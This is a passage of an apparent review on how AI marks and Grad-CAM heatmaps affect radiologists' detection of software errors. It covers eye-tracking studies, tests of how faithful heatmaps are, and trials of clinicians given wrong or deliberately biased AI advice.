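The changes in AUC, coverage and time spent on the lesion were statistically significant. The others were not, although the change in sensitivity came close. Gommers and colleagues counted a part of the breast as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. By that measure, radiologists with AI examined about a seventh less of the breast. They didn't look at the cancer any sooner, so the marks seem to have helped more by making them study it for longer than by guiding their eyes to it.

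Spending longer on a suspicious region can prevent decision failures, the most common kind of miss in Kundel and Nodine's scheme. But total reading time barely changed, so some of the extra second came from time spent on the rest of the breast. This helps when the AI has marked the cancer, but an unmarked cancer lies in the part of the image that now gets less attention. In 2012, Drew and colleagues found the same narrowing of attention using letters, along with more misses among unmarked targets.

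In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers told the RSNA that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. She acknowledged that overreliance could lead to missed cancers, but thought the risk fairly small because AI now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. The averages she and her colleagues report don't separate out the cancers the AI missed, so they don't show how many of those the radiologists caught.

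Their results and Taib's can both be right, because the overall effect depends on the proportion of AI errors in the test set. Suppose an AI system misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and the share of these that radiologists find falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's study. Radiologists then miss about 3 cancers they would otherwise have found. If the marks also help them find an extra 5% of the other 90, they gain 4 or 5, and the trial shows an improvement. If the AI instead misses 35 of every 100, as it did in Taib's test set, the same changes in detection rates mean that radiologists miss 11 more cancers and find only 3 extra.

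### More coverage, but no protection

A pilot study of chest X-rays suggests that software errors might mislead even people who keep searching the entire image, so narrower search may not be the whole explanation. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 X-rays, first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate software with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and told the radiologists so. Of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass, 96 had a correct box, 12 had none and 12 had a box in the wrong place.

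On the correctly boxed images, the radiologists reached the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes. But they spent 4.9 more seconds on each image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, the opposite of what Gommers and colleagues found in mammograms. The eye-tracking analysis left out the images where the boxes were wrong, so it doesn't show how the radiologists searched those.

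The accuracy figures include the 24 abnormalities that were not correctly boxed. Subtracting the correctly boxed abnormalities from each radiologist's total gives the number of these 24 that she found.

| Radiologist's experience | Found without a correct box (of 24): unaided, then with boxes | Overall sensitivity: unaided, then with boxes | Specificity: unaided, then with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
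| 11 years | 14, then 17 | 67.5%, then 80.8% | 95.0%, then 76.7% |
| 5 years | 16, then 2 | 79.2%, then 80.8% | 63.3%, then 81.7% |
| 1 year | 11, then 13 | 60.0%, then 79.2% | 96.7%, then 86.7% |

The radiologist with five years' experience is the clearest example in this literature of a reader becoming more accurate overall while catching fewer of the software's errors. With the boxes, her sensitivity and specificity both rose, and she was right on 146 of the 180 images instead of 133. But she found only 2 of the 24 abnormalities that the boxes failed to mark, compared with 16 when she read without them. Her accuracy with the boxes was close to the 80% they would have achieved alone. She was also the fastest of the three, taking a median of about 5 seconds per correctly boxed image, while the others took 13 to 15.

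The other two caught slightly more of the unmarked abnormalities with the boxes than without. They also raised more false alarms, so they may just have become more willing to report something. Three people are far too few to say which response is typical, but they do show that a reader who has almost stopped checking can go undetected in both the average across readers and her own overall accuracy.

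### Are misses worse than false marks?

Five of these studies allow a comparison of unaided and assisted decisions on cases the software got wrong. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of correct decisions without the software's output, then the share with it.

| Study | Real findings the software missed | Healthy cases it falsely marked |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 46%, then 21% (no mark); 66%, then 53% (mark elsewhere) | 87%, then 92% |
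| Taplin and colleagues | 37%, then 30% | not available |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 97%, then 67–79% | 49%, then 14–20% |
| Taib and colleagues | 71%, then 39% | 21%, then 39% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, three readers pooled | 57%, then 44% | 86%, then 64% |

In all five studies, which cover old CAD, current AI and simulated advice, radiologists did worse with the software than without it on findings that it missed. The size of the drop varies widely, and the test sets differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

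The evidence on false marks is mixed. Hall concludes from Taib's study that they pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgement. That may hold for mammography software that marks many healthy women, since readers learn that most marks are false. In both chest X-ray studies, false marks also misled the radiologists, who had reason to think that a positive result was usually right. If mammography software becomes more selective, its users may become less sceptical of its marks.

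Misses would probably still do more harm than false marks in screening. If a false mark leads to a recall, further tests give other people a chance to correct the mistake, but a missed cancer may not be found until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening round. Double reading offers less protection if both readers see the same unmarked image, because the lack of a mark can reassure them both.

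AuntMinnie reports that, because of this imbalance, Taib's team advises manufacturers to set their thresholds so that the software misses as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false marks. The team also advises against increasing the number of marks. With any given system, these two aims conflict, because a lower threshold finds more cancers by marking more regions. Readers in the study already spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none. A lower threshold would also make the remaining misses rarer, and therefore harder to catch.

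## Can a heatmap show that a model is wrong?

A heatmap is meant to show part of the reason for a model's answer, unlike the detection marks in most of these studies. In theory, an overseer who sees the colour on a hospital label instead of the lungs will know to distrust the answer. This can work only if a model's errors are visible in its heatmaps. Researchers can check whether they are without asking anyone to read an X-ray.

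### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced what is now one of the most common ways to make a heatmap. They designed it for convolutional neural networks, which classify an image by passing many small filters over it. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. The network uses the last set of feature maps to calculate a score for each possible diagnosis.

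Grad-CAM works backwards from the score for one diagnosis:

1. Take the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. For each map, calculate how much the score would change if the value at each position rose slightly (the gradient). The average over all positions is the map's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results, position by position.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
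5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

If *y* is the score, A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and Z is the number of positions, then the weight of map *k* and the heatmap are:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i,j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

In an invented example, a network that detects collapsed lungs has two feature maps with four positions each. Map 1 has a weight of 0.5, so it counts in favour of a collapsed lung. Map 2 has a weight of −0.2 and counts against it.

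| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |

The finished heatmap is red at the top left and blank along the bottom. The blank area is misleading because the network detected features there that counted against the diagnosis. An older method called CAM can keep these negative values. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate cancer images, an expert judged that CAM's maps correctly picked out patterns of both cancerous and non-cancerous tissue.

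Heatmaps are also much coarser than they look, because each one is enlarged from a small grid, which gives the coloured patch its smooth outline. The grid was 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. It was 10 by 10 in a chest X-ray model that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). On an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, each cell of a 10-by-10 grid is 4 centimetres across, wider than a lung nodule.

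The weighted sums in the example add up to 1.8. In many networks, including the one that Chapagai and colleagues trained, this total equals the score for the diagnosis, apart from a constant. The map before step 4 is therefore the score spread out over the image. It can show where the evidence is, but it is not an independent check on whether the evidence is good.

Perturbation methods change the image and record how the output changes. *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray* describes occlusion, in which a researcher covers one part of the image at a time with a grey box. If the score falls, the covered part mattered. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results, while SHAP estimates each region's fair share of the score. These methods test the model more directly, but they are slow, and an X-ray with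 a grey box on it is unlike anything in the training data. Covering one of two tumours may also leave the score almost unchanged, so that neither appears to matter.

The methods often give different results for the same model. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network, the correlation between LIME and the other two methods ranged from 0.06 to 0.45.

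### Which errors would be visible?

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where the evidence for a diagnosis lies, so it can reveal only errors of location.

| The model's error | What the heatmap shows | Can an overseer see the error? |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on a label, tube or other irrelevant object | Colour on the object | Often |
| It responds to the right tissue but gives the wrong diagnosis | Colour on the tissue | No |
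| It misses a lesion | No colour on the lesion | No, a healthy image looks the same |
| It relies on a cue spread over the whole image | Colour with no clear pattern, or on plausible tissue | No |

Heatmaps are best at exposing models that rely on irrelevant objects. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that some models for detecting collapsed lungs have learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. A heatmap centred on the drain would expose this. But the model's answer may well be right in that case, since patients with a drain often do have a collapsed lung. The model is more likely to fail on untreated patients, who have no drain for a heatmap to highlight.

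When a model mistakes a harmless mass for cancer, the heatmap should highlight the mass, just as it would if the mass were cancerous. Some developers try to make heatmaps more faithful by building the explanation into the model. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, presents a chest X-ray model that works patch by patch and needs no separate method to explain it. This design could establish which patches produced the score, but the heatmap should still highlight the harmless mass.

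Misses are even harder to catch with a heatmap. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM showed no relevant activation when a network confidently classified malignant cases as normal. A blank map, like a mammogram with no marks, gives an overseer no cue that something was missed.

Heatmaps can give some sign that a model has missed a finding. Chapagai and colleagues examined findings their convolutional network had not flagged. If one missed finding and one correctly rejected finding were drawn at random, the missed finding would have the heatmap more concentrated on the chest 65% of the time at the hospital that supplied the training data and 78% of the time in Vietnam. To use this, a radiologist would have to look at heatmaps for every diagnosis the model had rejected. She could get much the same information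 from a list of the scores that fell just short of the threshold.

A heatmap can't show that a model's threshold for flagging a case is wrong, because the threshold has nothing to do with where the model found its evidence. At Stanford, the same network flagged only about 1 of 121 cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), although it ranked patients with oedema above those without it fairly well (AUC 0.83). The researchers had set the threshold on images from another hospital, and it was far too high for Stanford's.

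Heatmaps also fail to reveal cues that cover the whole image, but for a different reason. A heatmap highlights regions, so it can't single out a cue like texture that is present everywhere. For example, some mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images learned features of those images that happened to correlate with the diagnosis, and then did worse on images from other manufacturers' machines.

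### Does the heatmap reflect what the model computed?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation between the two was weak, at 0.254, where 1 would mean that they ranked every part of the image in the same order. The best earlier method they tested scored 0.220.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the learned values in trained networks with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what a network has learned, so its heatmaps should change. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, and from a sharper version of Grad-CAM that incorporates it, stayed almost the same.

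In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks could memorise these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

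These results cast doubt on an early argument for heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of maps from two networks, and the workers tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable. But the maps came from the same two methods that later failed the randomisation test. The networks also had different architectures, so the workers may have responded to the architecture rather than to what each network had learned. The workers saw only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the study did not test whether heatmaps reveal mistakes.

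The randomisation test has critics too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed once the researchers had redesigned the tasks, for instance by putting several objects in an image and letting only one determine the label. They did not dispute that a useful map must depend on the model. But a method can pass the test and still be poor at identifying errors, as Grad-CAM did for both of the models that Chapagai and colleagues trained.

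In a more demanding test, called a deletion test, the researcher removes parts of the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied both tests to a breast MRI model, and the results depended on how they removed parts of the image. Blacking out parts in random order gave an area of 0.355, and the heatmap methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly better than chance. When they instead made the model ignore the removed parts, random order gave 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336, a clear difference. The second procedure is probably fairer, because black patches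 are unusual inputs that can themselves disrupt the model.

Grad-CAM's maps contained information about this model. But most of the methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, even though their deletion scores differed considerably. A radiologist could not have told the more faithful maps from the less faithful ones by looking at them.

Few developers have done such tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of the 179 studies that used some form of explanation, only one formally measured its quality. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that anyone using Grad-CAM report which layer the map came from, run randomisation and deletion tests, and compare the maps with experts' annotations.

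### Does it point to the abnormality?

Comparing a heatmap with an expert's outline measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The best-known comparison is by Saporta and colleagues (2022), who tested seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, all seven were worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities. Grad-CAM was the best, but its overlap with the correct outlines averaged 24% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, concluded that heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual decisions.

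More recent results vary with the task. A common measure is the share of cases in which the map's strongest point falls inside the expert's outline. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 91% on 912 CT images. The failures were mostly on very small or faint nodules. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites lower scores on mammograms, with 41% for Grad-CAM and 30% and 35% for two related methods.

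Chapagai and colleagues used some of the same Stanford X-rays as Saporta. Grad-CAM's strongest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with their convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Radiologists scored 88.8%. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time, but on the Vietnamese images they hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time. An enlarged heart is easy to hit because it is big and always in roughly the same place.

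When a heatmap doesn't highlight the abnormality, the map may misrepresent what the model used, or it may correctly show that the model relied on something else. An overseer can't tell which from the heatmap, and only the second is a reason to distrust the model.

### Is a plausible heatmap evidence of a correct answer?

To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained their two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then examined 303,768 decisions by each model on new images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured plausibility by dividing the share of each heatmap that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so an evenly spread map scores 1.

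They then used AUC to measure how well this measure separated correct flags from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence is how far the model's score was above the threshold for flagging a finding. The figures are for the convolutional network.

| Hospital | Flags that were false | AUC of heatmap plausibility | AUC of model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 64% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
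| Stanford | 47% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The plausibility of a heatmap did not help identify false flags at the two American hospitals, and it helped somewhat in Hanoi. Most of the signal in Hanoi seems to have come from the mix of diagnoses, because the AUC for any single diagnosis was typically about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The model's confidence was a better guide everywhere, though still a modest one. In Hanoi, 57% of the flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most plausible heatmaps lowered it to 50%.

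Adding plausibility to a confidence-based error detector did not help either. The researchers tuned the combined detector at the training hospital, where flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such flags were less likely to be wrong, so including the heatmaps made the detector worse.

Obviously implausible maps were also rare. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had a map less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map. Even if all those flags were false, an overseer who looked for such maps would have caught at most about one in sixteen false flags.

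The measure is crude, though. A radiologist would ask whether the colour lay on a particular nodule, not just somewhere on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues did not test any radiologists. If a radiologist inspects the coloured area and finds healthy tissue, she has a good reason to reject the flag. But she finds the error by reading the tissue herself, and uses the heatmap only to see where to look, which a plain box would have shown her as well.

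A plausible heatmap should do little to change a radiologist's mind about whether a flag is correct. Suppose a model flags 100 X-rays and is right about 80 of them. The heatmap looks plausible for 95% of the correct flags and 85% of the false ones. Of the 93 flags with plausible heatmaps, 76 are correct, or about 82%, compared with 80% of all flags.

| | Plausible map | Implausible map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
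| Correct flags | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| False flags | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a plausible map if the flag is correct, divided by the probability of seeing one if it is false. Here it is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. Before she sees the map, the odds that the flag is correct are 4 to 1. A plausible map raises them to about 4.5 to 1, so her confidence should rise only from 80% to 82%.

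An implausible map is stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.15, or one-third, which lowers the probability that the flag is correct to 57%, so the flag is still more likely to be right than wrong. If she rejected every flag with an implausible map, she would remove only 3 of the 20 false flags and lose 4 correct ones.

Studies that rate heatmaps only on correct answers therefore make only half of the necessary comparison. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed heatmaps for 100 chest X-rays that a model had classified correctly. In 95 of them, the colour at least partly matched the region where the clinicians expected the abnormality. Without the same figure for X-rays that the model got wrong, we can't tell whether a good match should reassure a clinician.

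### Finding a flawed model

The best defence of heatmaps is that developers have used them to find flaws that were not apparent from accuracy figures. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the same search but got only 82% right on a separate test. The heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on the separate test rose to 90%.

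The researchers wanted to know whether the model was flawed, not whether a particular answer was wrong, and they could look for a pattern across many images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model that relies on hospital labels produces a sensible-looking map for 70% of images, while a sound model does so for 95%. One sensible map divides the odds that the model is flawed by only about 1.4, but twenty in a row divide them by about 450 if the images are independent.

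Developers can also test their suspicions by changing the training data and seeing whether the model improves, which an overseer with one patient can't do. Even if she knew the model was biased, she would not know which of its answers were wrong, because a biased model can still be right about most people, as the doctor-nurse network was.

Developers also need some idea of what they are looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built flawed models. For one task, estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, they added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to all the training images from one age group, so that the model learned to rely on it. They then compared heatmaps from flawed and sound models, using four methods that did not include Grad-CAM.

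When an image contained the tag, the flawed model's heatmaps highlighted it, but so did the sound model's to a considerable extent, even though that model did not use the tag. Highlighting on an irrelevant object therefore does not prove that the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. The researchers concluded that, on images without the added cue, the heatmaps did not clearly show that anything was wrong.

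They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the model was flawed and people saw no explanation, their median answer was 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With heatmaps it was 3, whether or not people had been told what kind of flaw to look for. The heatmaps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it was given a method that tests for a named concept and had been warned which cues to suspect.

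Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps might contain clues that people cannot see. They trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes, then trained another program to tell from a single heatmap which kind of model had produced it. On models it had not encountered before, the program was right 80% of the time when the flaw was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe, and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that software might detect more in a heatmap than a person can, although medical images are much more varied than these shapes and the program needed many examples of models with a known flaw.

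## Do explanations help experts reject wrong AI advice?

A heatmap seldom contains enough information to show that the AI's answer is wrong, but it could still change how a radiologist responds to a wrong answer. She might look again at the highlighted tissue and notice that the AI has misjudged it, or she might take the highlighting as a sign that the AI had good grounds. To find out which happens more often, researchers have to give people wrong advice with and without an explanation, or with two different explanations. They also have to record how people respond to correct advice, because an explanation that made radiologists reject all advice would be useless, even though they would reject every wrong answer.

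Many trials of explanations cannot show whether they help experts reject wrong advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received only correct advice, with or without marks on the X-ray, so they had no errors to catch. Other studies measure how much clinicians trust the AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* covers seven such studies of medical imaging, four of which linked explanations to greater trust. Greater trust is useful when the AI is right, but it probably also makes clinicians less likely to question the AI when it is wrong.

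### Half as many wrong ratings followed

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024, with at least a month between sessions. They worked alone in the first session, with an AI system's suggested category in the second, and with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap in the third. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers had changed 30% of the suggestions by one category on a BI-RADS-like scale without telling the radiologists.

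That makes 60 altered mammograms, or 360 readings across the six radiologists in each session with AI. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the AI's suggestion before deciding. In the other half, she decided first and could change her mind after seeing the suggestion.

| When the radiologist saw the wrong category | What the researchers counted | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
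| Before deciding | Followed the wrong category | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first decision | Changed a correct decision to match it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The second row is clearer evidence that the AI did harm, because these radiologists had started with the right answer. Both rates fell by about half in the session with heatmaps.

On mammograms with unaltered suggestions, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided, so they had not just become suspicious of everything the AI suggested. The two least experienced radiologists improved most, following 41.7% of the wrong categories without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced followed 30.0% without heatmaps and still followed about one in six with them. With two people in each group, the difference between 41.7% and 30.0% is only seven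 readings, so it is weak evidence about the effect of experience.

The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. Every radiologist used the heatmaps last, after reading each mammogram twice and spending a session with an AI whose suggestions were off by one category in three cases out of ten. After a month she would probably have forgotten most of the mammograms, but she might well have remembered that the AI's ratings were sometimes strange. Remembering the mammograms or distrusting the AI could each have led her to follow fewer wrong suggestions, with or without a heatmap.

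Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than any product in clinical use would be. Pesapane and colleagues therefore present the result as a controlled demonstration that wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists and that the display can change how often this happens, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

### Did the heatmaps give the errors away?

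Changing the category on the screen does not change the network's score, so a Grad-CAM heatmap made in the usual way would still have shown the evidence for the original suggestion. If the network had rated a mass as suspicious and the researchers had lowered the rating to "probably benign", the radiologist would have seen a heatmap concentrated on the mass next to a reassuring category, and the conflict might have alerted her. When the network itself is wrong, the rating and the heatmap come from the same calculation, so they are less likely to conflict.

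The researchers could have avoided this, because Grad-CAM can produce a map for any category, including one the network rejected. AuntMinnieEurope does not say which kind of map the radiologists saw. If they saw the original map, they had a clue that real errors would not provide.

That clue probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Software often rescales each heatmap so that its strongest point is red regardless of the underlying score, which makes maps for neighbouring categories look similar. Changing a rating by one category also doesn't change where the mass is. Many of the altered ratings therefore probably came with a heatmap that didn't obviously contradict them.

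### How large was the effect?

Without heatmaps, the radiologists who saw the suggestion first followed the wrong category 65 times and did not follow it 115 times. With heatmaps, they followed it 32 times and did not follow it 148 times. The odds ratio from these counts is:

(32/148) ÷ (65/115) ≈ 0.38

The researchers' statistical model gave a weaker effect than the raw counts, with an odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). If radiologists without heatmaps follow 36% of the wrong categories, this odds ratio means that radiologists with heatmaps would follow about 24%, not 18%. Heatmaps would then prevent a third of these errors instead of half. The gap is similar for the decisions that radiologists changed, where the odds ratio is 0.41 from the counts and 0.61 from the model.

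The gap is hard to explain. A model of this kind usually accounts for some radiologists being more easily swayed than others and some mammograms being harder, which normally moves an odds ratio further from 1, not closer to it. The confidence interval is also surprisingly narrow. With 180 independent decisions in each condition, it would run from about 0.23 to 0.62, which is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. One guess is that the model included more decisions than the counts did, perhaps some with unaltered suggestions, which would explain both the gap and the narrow interval.

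No statistical adjustment could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of the third session, because the heatmaps appeared in that session and in no other.

### Heatmaps of deliberately biased models

A much larger trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which participants saw heatmaps. Malcom and Smith describe the trial in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's estimates. About half also saw heatmaps.

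For three of the six cases, the estimates came from models the researchers had trained to be biased. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. This should be the easiest kind of error to spot in a heatmap, because the highlighting is in the wrong place.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without AI.

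| Model | Estimates only | Estimates and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. With heatmaps, clinicians regained 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may not have helped. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still have been about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

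Jabbour's own explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. Someone who sees colour on a patient's bones has to work out that the model has picked up on age and used it as a shortcut. She might more naturally conclude that the heatmap is imprecise. That would be an understandable mistake, because heatmaps are often imprecise even when the model is right.

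Few of these clinicians would have trained as radiologists, and radiologists might do better. The accuracy figures also cover three diagnoses for each patient, and a biased model can be right about some of them. For example, many people over 80 with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. The figures therefore don't measure how often clinicians caught the model's errors.

### Heatmaps and boxes made by radiologists

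Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested radiologists, but with heatmaps drawn by hand. In their online experiments, 92 radiologists chose a BI-RADS category for each breast in 15 mammograms. The supposed AI gave a wrong category for 8 of the 30 breasts. It was off by one category for six of them and by two categories for the other two. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

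One group could see only the suggestions. A second could also open the heatmaps, and a third could open the heatmaps and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of the mass. The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the readings where one was available, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. But they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of readings, so the experiment hardly tested the chart's effect.

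The comparison between groups is weaker than the total of 92 radiologists suggests, because they were divided among seven groups, three in this experiment and four in a second one about attitudes to AI. If the groups were equal, each had about 13 people. The researchers also compared errors across all decisions, including the majority where the AI was right. If heatmaps had improved accuracy on wrong suggestions by 18 points, about the size of the fall in Pesapane's study, overall accuracy would have risen by only 5 points, a difference that could easily go undetected with groups of 13.

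The low catch rate of 28% may be more informative, because six of the seven groups, including everyone in the attitude experiment, could open the heatmaps. It therefore mostly describes radiologists who had an explanation available. Only 30% of their disagreements with the AI were appropriate, meaning that the suggestion was wrong and they departed from it in the right direction. In the other 70%, their own answer was wrong. Radiologists who consulted a wrong suggestion and still chose correctly spent 89 seconds on the case, compared with an average of 79.

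RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues that compared two kinds of explanation. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which drew boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds.

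| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians did slightly worse with boxes, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Since six of every eight suggestions were right, overall accuracy comes to about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with comparison images. A hospital that chose on overall accuracy would choose the boxes, and its physicians would still accept most of the AI's errors.

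Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time considering the advice and were quicker to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "reliance without verification". It happened even though the physicians had to open the X-ray before they could see any advice. But every physician saw one of two kinds of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than none.

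### Text, heatmaps or both

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested explanations on a model's own errors. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time.

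Each participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The order of these conditions was random. A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated the written explanations, so they included details such as the location and size of a shadow, as a radiologist might.

Three radiologists had also rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. These ratings do not measure faithfulness, or whether the suggestion was right. An AI might wrongly suggest bleeding in the lungs while accurately pointing out shadows of the kind that bleeding can cause. Kayser and colleagues named the four combinations:

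| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong suggestion | Misleading | Revealing |

Across all the X-rays, no kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. If the text accompanying a wrong suggestion was relatively accurate, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

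Text explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI in general, with 67.3% agreement when suggestions came with text alone and an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped when a right suggestion came with a poor explanation. In those cases, people shown text did 6.6 points better than those shown heatmaps. But text did not make people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

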